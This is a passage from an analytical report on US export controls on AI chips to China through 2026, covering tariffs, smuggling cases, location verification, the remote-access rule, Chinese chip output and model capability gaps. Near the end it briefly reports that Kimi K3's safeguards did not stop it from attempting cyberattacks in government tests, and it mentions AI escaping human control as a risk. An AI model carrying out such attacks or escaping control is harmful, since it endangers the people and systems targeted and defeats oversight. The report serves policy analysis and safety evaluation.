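The testing requirement also helps Washington collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to send the chips there before shipping them to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

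The tariff is legally safer than the 15 per cent deal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, and the licensing office doesn't collect the money. But it is hard to see how chips threaten national security by passing through an American laboratory on their way to China, and a court could decide that the tariff is in effect an export tax.

### The reaction in Congress

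Some of the strongest opposition came from Trump's own party. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to put the company out of business. Copying was the weaker part of his case, since China lacked the machines to make H200s in quantity even with the design. The number of chips was a better reason for concern. It also worried Amodei, who compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

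Members of both parties supported bills to limit the president's discretion:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by the end of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | The Senate passed it within the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips | Members introduced it in both chambers in May 2025 |
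| SAFE CHIPS Act | Make the Commerce Department refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy, for 30 months | Senators from both parties introduced it in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can with arms sales | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the renting of chips | The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 |

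None of these proposals stopped the H200 sales, but the administration adopted parts of two. The January rule's protection for American orders resembles the GAIN AI Act, and BIS addressed chip rental in its November rule.

### Beijing holds back the chips

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each. But in January Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country.

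By May, Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials would let some firms buy a limited number of the chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models. Beijing wanted these firms to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. The policy reserved Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and gave domestic suppliers a market for the rest.

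By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the last American export check, and only the Chinese government was keeping them off the mainland. The stockpile was about twelve times the 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years, and the H200 is somewhat better than the H100.

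The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain because, at $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia reported for the latest quarter. Nvidia may have booked some of the revenue in other quarters or still owned some of the chips, or the two sources may have been wrong.

Beijing did not try to stop all purchases of American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the US rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. This suggests that China had not simply decided to do without Nvidia. It also shows that buyers can try to assemble a lot of computing power from chips below the limits, although weaker chips are harder to combine for training.

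On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, that is about 90,000 H200s, and the tariff on them could have been as much as $600 million. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast.

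Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits are the most obvious explanation, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stockpile that its customers could not collect. American politics may also have played a part. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The halt came eleven months after Trump authorised the sales, and the January rule had not changed.

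### Smuggling

Chips also reached China through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to infer the total from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. The *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025.

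Prosecutors have invoices and shipping records, so their figures are firmer, but they cover only the people they caught:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use them.
- On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
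- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent many on to China, and that the conspirators had set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

If prosecutors prove the last case, it will undermine Sacks's assurance that an inspector can simply count the racks. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion but not $100 billion, and this case would exceed the lower figure but remain far below the higher one.

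By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million), roughly three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Smugglers were therefore still getting Blackwells into the country, but not nearly enough to meet demand. Beijing's own import limits must account for part of the H200's price rise.

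The most prominent unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips and that American officials were investigating whether some had gone to China. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said its own checks had found no diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials still suspected the company in November 2026.

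If Megaspeed sent the chips to China without a licence, it committed a crime. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it probably broke no rule, because the controls did not yet cover renting. The case became more politically important in November, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He had been the most effective lobbyist for chip sales to China, and he left a week before BIS issued its next rule.

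### Location verification

The Chip Security Act would combat smuggling by requiring a way to verify chips' locations. In the usual proposal, each chip holds a secret digital key. Trusted servers at known locations each send the chip a random number, which it signs with the key and returns. Each server times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

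Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. Smugglers cannot shorten that time unless they extract the key from the chip and use it closer to the server.

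A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is not in China, but a slow one proves much less, because congested networks also cause delays. A disconnected chip sends no reply, and an investigator then has to find out whether it is in China, broken or in storage. The method is also too imprecise to distinguish between nearby places on either side of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. It cannot identify the user either, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every test.

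Nvidia opposed a legal requirement, arguing in August 2025 that building tracking devices or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. That is a serious objection to a mechanism that can disable a chip remotely, but a timing check doesn't need one. Nvidia conceded much of this in December 2025, when it said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from network delays, but the software was optional and a smuggler would not install it.

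China's objection to a compulsory location check is harder to answer. Its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking in the H20, and the check would give them another reason to keep American chips out. This may not matter to people who want to restrict sales, but it conflicts with the administration's aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### The remote access rule

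Renting chips had been legal because BIS did not regard it as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had taken this view of cloud computing in 2009 and again in 2014. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to that Chinese-owned company.

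BIS closed most of that gap with a rule it released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule controls the supply of the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

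Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s. On that many H800s, which each have the same TPP as an H200, DeepSeek's V3 training run would have taken about five months instead of two. A Chinese company willing to wait could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. It could not rent the far larger clusters that train the most advanced models.

To stop operators from dividing a large cluster among several sites, the rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning they share work and data as one system. A customer could still rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well for running models and for small experiments, but badly for one large training run.

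Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which spares an important business for companies like ByteDance. But the same chips can train language models, so BIS will have to find out what customers run on them.

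The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers it unusually likely that chips are diverted to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. Microsoft can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

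BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make before producing advanced chips for designers they do not know well, and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the licence requirement for model weights. The new system names only five countries, whereas Biden's limited nearly every country. But it revives the complaint that Washington ranks its partners, and it adds an open advantage for American cloud companies.

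The rule also comments on whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster describes several of these statements as "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to worry if BIS now treats some of those projects as violations.

The announcement exposed a disagreement within the government, or at least an unusual division of labour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Yet The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the Commerce Department as completing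 the rule itself, and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have used the wording to disown a rule it disliked, or the Treasury may have wanted credit for a rule it supported. BIS still has to issue the licences and enforce the limits.

The rule took effect during the week scheduled for the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Beijing had bargained with rare-earth magnets during the H20 dispute and could do so again. If Chinese companies lose access to their rented chips in February, the quickest replacement will be the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing can choose to release at any time.

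## What the evidence shows by the end of 2026

### What would count as working

People who say the controls work can mean that China has less computing power, that its AI models are worse, that its military is slower to use AI, or that the United States will keep its lead for years. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. Chip counts can show whether China is short of computing power, and tests can compare its models with American ones. Evidence on military use would have to come from China's military, which publishes very little. Evidence of a lasting lead would be a gap that persisted while China tried hard to close it.

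All of these judgements also depend on how China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. China might have fallen behind on chips anyway, because American companies spend far more on data centres. Researchers have to rely on clues, such as how many chips Chinese companies order but do not receive.

### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that China produces. Its main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the total processing performance (TPP) of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic.

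On paper the 950 is also weaker than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, probably because of yield, the share of chips without a fatal defect. The 910C combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank each piece to about 400. Yield falls exponentially as area grows. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 per cent at 137 square millimetres yields only 12 per cent at 800. At the same defect rate, yield would be about 18 per cent at 665 and 35 per cent at 400. SMIC's real yields may differ, but Tom's Hardware reports that it gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC does on similar processes. Tom's Hardware also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar work.

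High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Ascend production. But Chinese companies had been living off about 13 million HBM stacks that they imported shortly before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei responded by making one version of the 950 with slower, more plentiful memory. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how little of it uses Chinese HBM:

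| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by the H100's. It ignores memory and software, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

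Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Prices also point to a severe shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which a $40,000 B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Huawei card. At the new price, the B300 provides more than six times as much.

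### Chinese and American output compared

If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 80 per cent of Chinese production, the national total is about 1.1 million. The production target of Cambricon, the next most important designer, provides a rough check. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If those chips matched Huawei's average performance, they would add about 290,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the two firms' total to just under 1.2 million, not counting smaller firms.

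Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Stanford University's AI institute puts Nvidia's share of the world's existing AI compute at just over 60 per cent (Stanford HAI, 2026). If that share also holds for new chips, American designers will supply about 37 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than 30 times China's output. TSMC makes nearly all of the American chips in Taiwan, so this comparison shows what each country's companies can obtain but is a poor measure of what its factories can make.

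### Why the forecasts disagree

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) is the best-known statement of the doubters' case. It assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, and also tested "very aggressive" assumptions of 800,000 and two million. Epoch AI now believes that Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025, and The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000. Both figures are about twice the paper's main assumption for that year. The paper's conclusion still holds, because Nvidia's output was so large that even 800,000 Huawei chips came to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power by the Council's calculation.

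Much of the disagreement over chip numbers for 2025 is about what to count. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon from TSMC despite the controls, so an estimate of what China could make from its own parts will be far lower than a count of what Huawei shipped. Each 910C uses two pieces, so a count of pieces will be about double a count of finished chips. These differences probably explain some of the gap between SemiAnalysis's figure and the 200,000 that Kessler gave Congress.

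Forecasts for later years depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even then Huawei could make only about one million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei says in its roadmap that it will double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations and join thousands of them into single systems. But Nvidia is improving its chips too. Huawei's main way to compensate for SMIC's older technology is to stack layers of processing circuits, and it does not plan an Ascend chip that does this until 2030.

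People who think China is becoming self-reliant in AI chips usually compare Huawei with China's needs rather than with Nvidia. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, conclude that China is "approaching practical self-sufficiency", though with a substantial loss of efficiency. Both claims could be true even if Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but about as much as the world's total AI compute in Stanford HAI's latest count.

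### Shares of the world's computing power

One year's output is only part of a country's total compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's separate database of chip owners and puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured in electrical power. This measure overstates the computing capacity of countries with older chips, which do fewer calculations per watt.

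Both figures could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound because so much of the infrastructure is hidden. Smuggling adds uncertainty, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. A count by location also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The controls appear to have caused at least part of the shortage. Before them, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so its share of new chips has probably fallen by about half. Some of that fall reflects the boom in American spending. Stronger evidence is that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those orders were nearly double China's expected output, and the companies evidently wanted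 far more compute than they had. In 2026, however, Beijing's own import limits kept many of those chips out, so American policy was no longer the only cause of the shortage.

### The gap between the best models

Measured in months, Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. CAISI then found the scores that best fit the results and measured the lag as the time since American models first reached the same ability.

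The measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, which developers cannot train for. V4 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on an unpublished software test V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

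Other measures give similar or smaller gaps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and uses it to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so this is a fair substitute for a national comparison. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which used 70 narrow tests of hacking skill.

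| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

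The difference is even smaller in public voting. On Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March, according to The Next Web (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. These votes are a weak test of how well the models do difficult work, because many everyday questions are easy for both.

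In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 still trailed American models in cyberattack tests, so the headline went too far. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

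These results are also the closest thing to public evidence on military use. They show Chinese models behind in a skill that armed forces want, although K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. They do not show what China's army has. The army may be the last to suffer from a chip shortage, because running a model for a military task takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers, and Beijing can direct scarce chips to the users it cares about most.

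### What Chinese developers say and what they train on

Chinese developers complain about a shortage of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek again called compute a constraint in a technical paper in December 2025. In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Liang named compute as the one thing keeping Chinese companies from catching up. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, had not verified the transcript but said that Liang's frustration over the publicity had helped to stop a funding round. Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to stress the need for compute, but he had said the same thing before.

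DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips and, Reuters reported, used them for some of the training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that "training" could mean the later stages, which need less computing than the long first stage. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but put Nvidia's advantage in training at eight to ten times. According to Epoch AI, an earlier attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips had failed even with Huawei's engineers on site.

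The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model is LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, or fragment of text, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens and then by six, which gives about 10^25 operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a cluster of that size could perform them in about 33 days, so Meituan's claim is plausible. But LongCat performs well below the leading models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training.

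### Why a large compute gap produces a small model gap

Better methods explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI reports that an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, performs comparably to Grok 4, from the American company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which Chinese developers can also do. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, though they had to guess how much text it was trained on. Epoch AI's estimates for American models, which it labels speculative, include 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. By these estimates, K3 used more than a third as much computing as GPT-5, but only about a twentieth as much as Grok 4. The difference in computing between two training runs can be much smaller than the difference between countries,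 but it isn't always.

A lag of several months is roughly what a serious compute shortage should produce. The Council on Foreign Relations says that compute for leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, and Amodei guessed that methods improve fourfold a year. Together, these rates would make the leading models' effective compute grow almost 17-fold a year. China has about a seventh of America's compute. At that growth rate, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about eight months behind. If training runs have stopped growing and only methods improve, the lag would be about 17 months. The calculation is crude, but it shows why an eight-month gap is not evidence that the controls failed.

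National totals also do not measure how much compute one developer can use. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China could match American models while the United States kept a large advantage in how widely it could use them. Consistent with that, Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, though lower Chinese prices must explain some of the difference.

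Chinese developers may also be copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This costs much less than discovering the same abilities independently. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. American companies build their public models to refuse hacking requests, so a copier has few good examples to learn from. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. If distillation matters a great deal, it limits what chip controls can achieve, because Chinese models will improve whenever American ones do. It also makes it harder for Chinese developers to overtake American ones, because distillation requires a better model to learn from.

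### American losses and Chinese investment

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours technology companies' access to world markets, repeated the early objection that American chip firms need Chinese sales to pay for research. A chip shortage weakened this objection in 2023, and the shortage has not ended. HBM is so scarce that Nvidia is considering using less of it in a future flagship chip, so each chip it does not sell to China frees memory for a chip it can sell to another buyer. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, about a quarter of what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the whole Chinese AI chip market was worth.

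The controls almost certainly increased Chinese investment in chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to escape dependence on Western chips. Private investors and companies have also committed money. Shares in the memory chipmaker CXMT rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. However, a worldwide memory shortage would have helped CXMT anyway, and China already had a reason to invest after Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, three years before the AI chip rules.

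The clearest sign of the controls' influence is that Chinese firms are investing in chipmaking methods the controls still leave open to them. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which requires machines that bond chips together, and the controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. This investment has not yet given Chinese firms enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The controls have made them determined competitors, but they will have little to sell abroad until they have enough of it.

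### The argument over catastrophic risk

Some supporters worry most about AI that escapes human control or helps someone kill many people. Amodei has argued that denying China chips gives American developers a lead they can use to build AI more carefully. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, compares AI chips to the material for nuclear bombs. If governments know who has the chips, they can enforce limits on what anyone builds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for such limits.

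A lead gives the leader time for safety work only if it slows down. American developers compete with each other as well as with China, so a company that paused for six months would fall behind another American company before it fell behind a Chinese one. Only a rule that bound all American developers would let the country use its lead this way. Open models shorten the time available. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

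Enforcing limits through chips is more promising for very large training runs, because they need big clusters, which are expensive and hard to hide. But Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that about 27,000 Huawei 950DT chips could train a model like K3 in 90 days. The United States cannot withhold chips that China makes itself, so limiting runs of that size would require China's consent and inspections in Chinese data centres.

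Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued the opposite in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025). They wrote that trying to win makes both countries less safe and that the two should cooperate on shared dangers. Their argument is persuasive about the politics, since Beijing has little reason to trust inspections proposed by a government that is trying to hold it back. It is weaker on the technology, because Chinese companies would still race each other without the controls, and with two million H200s they could train larger models sooner.

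Because of the controls, China would lose less if a war over Taiwan closed TSMC's factories, while American AI companies would lose almost their entire supply of new chips. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply disruption as America's, which gives Beijing a strong reason for restraint. A government that believed it was about to lose a decisive contest over AI might still accept that damage.
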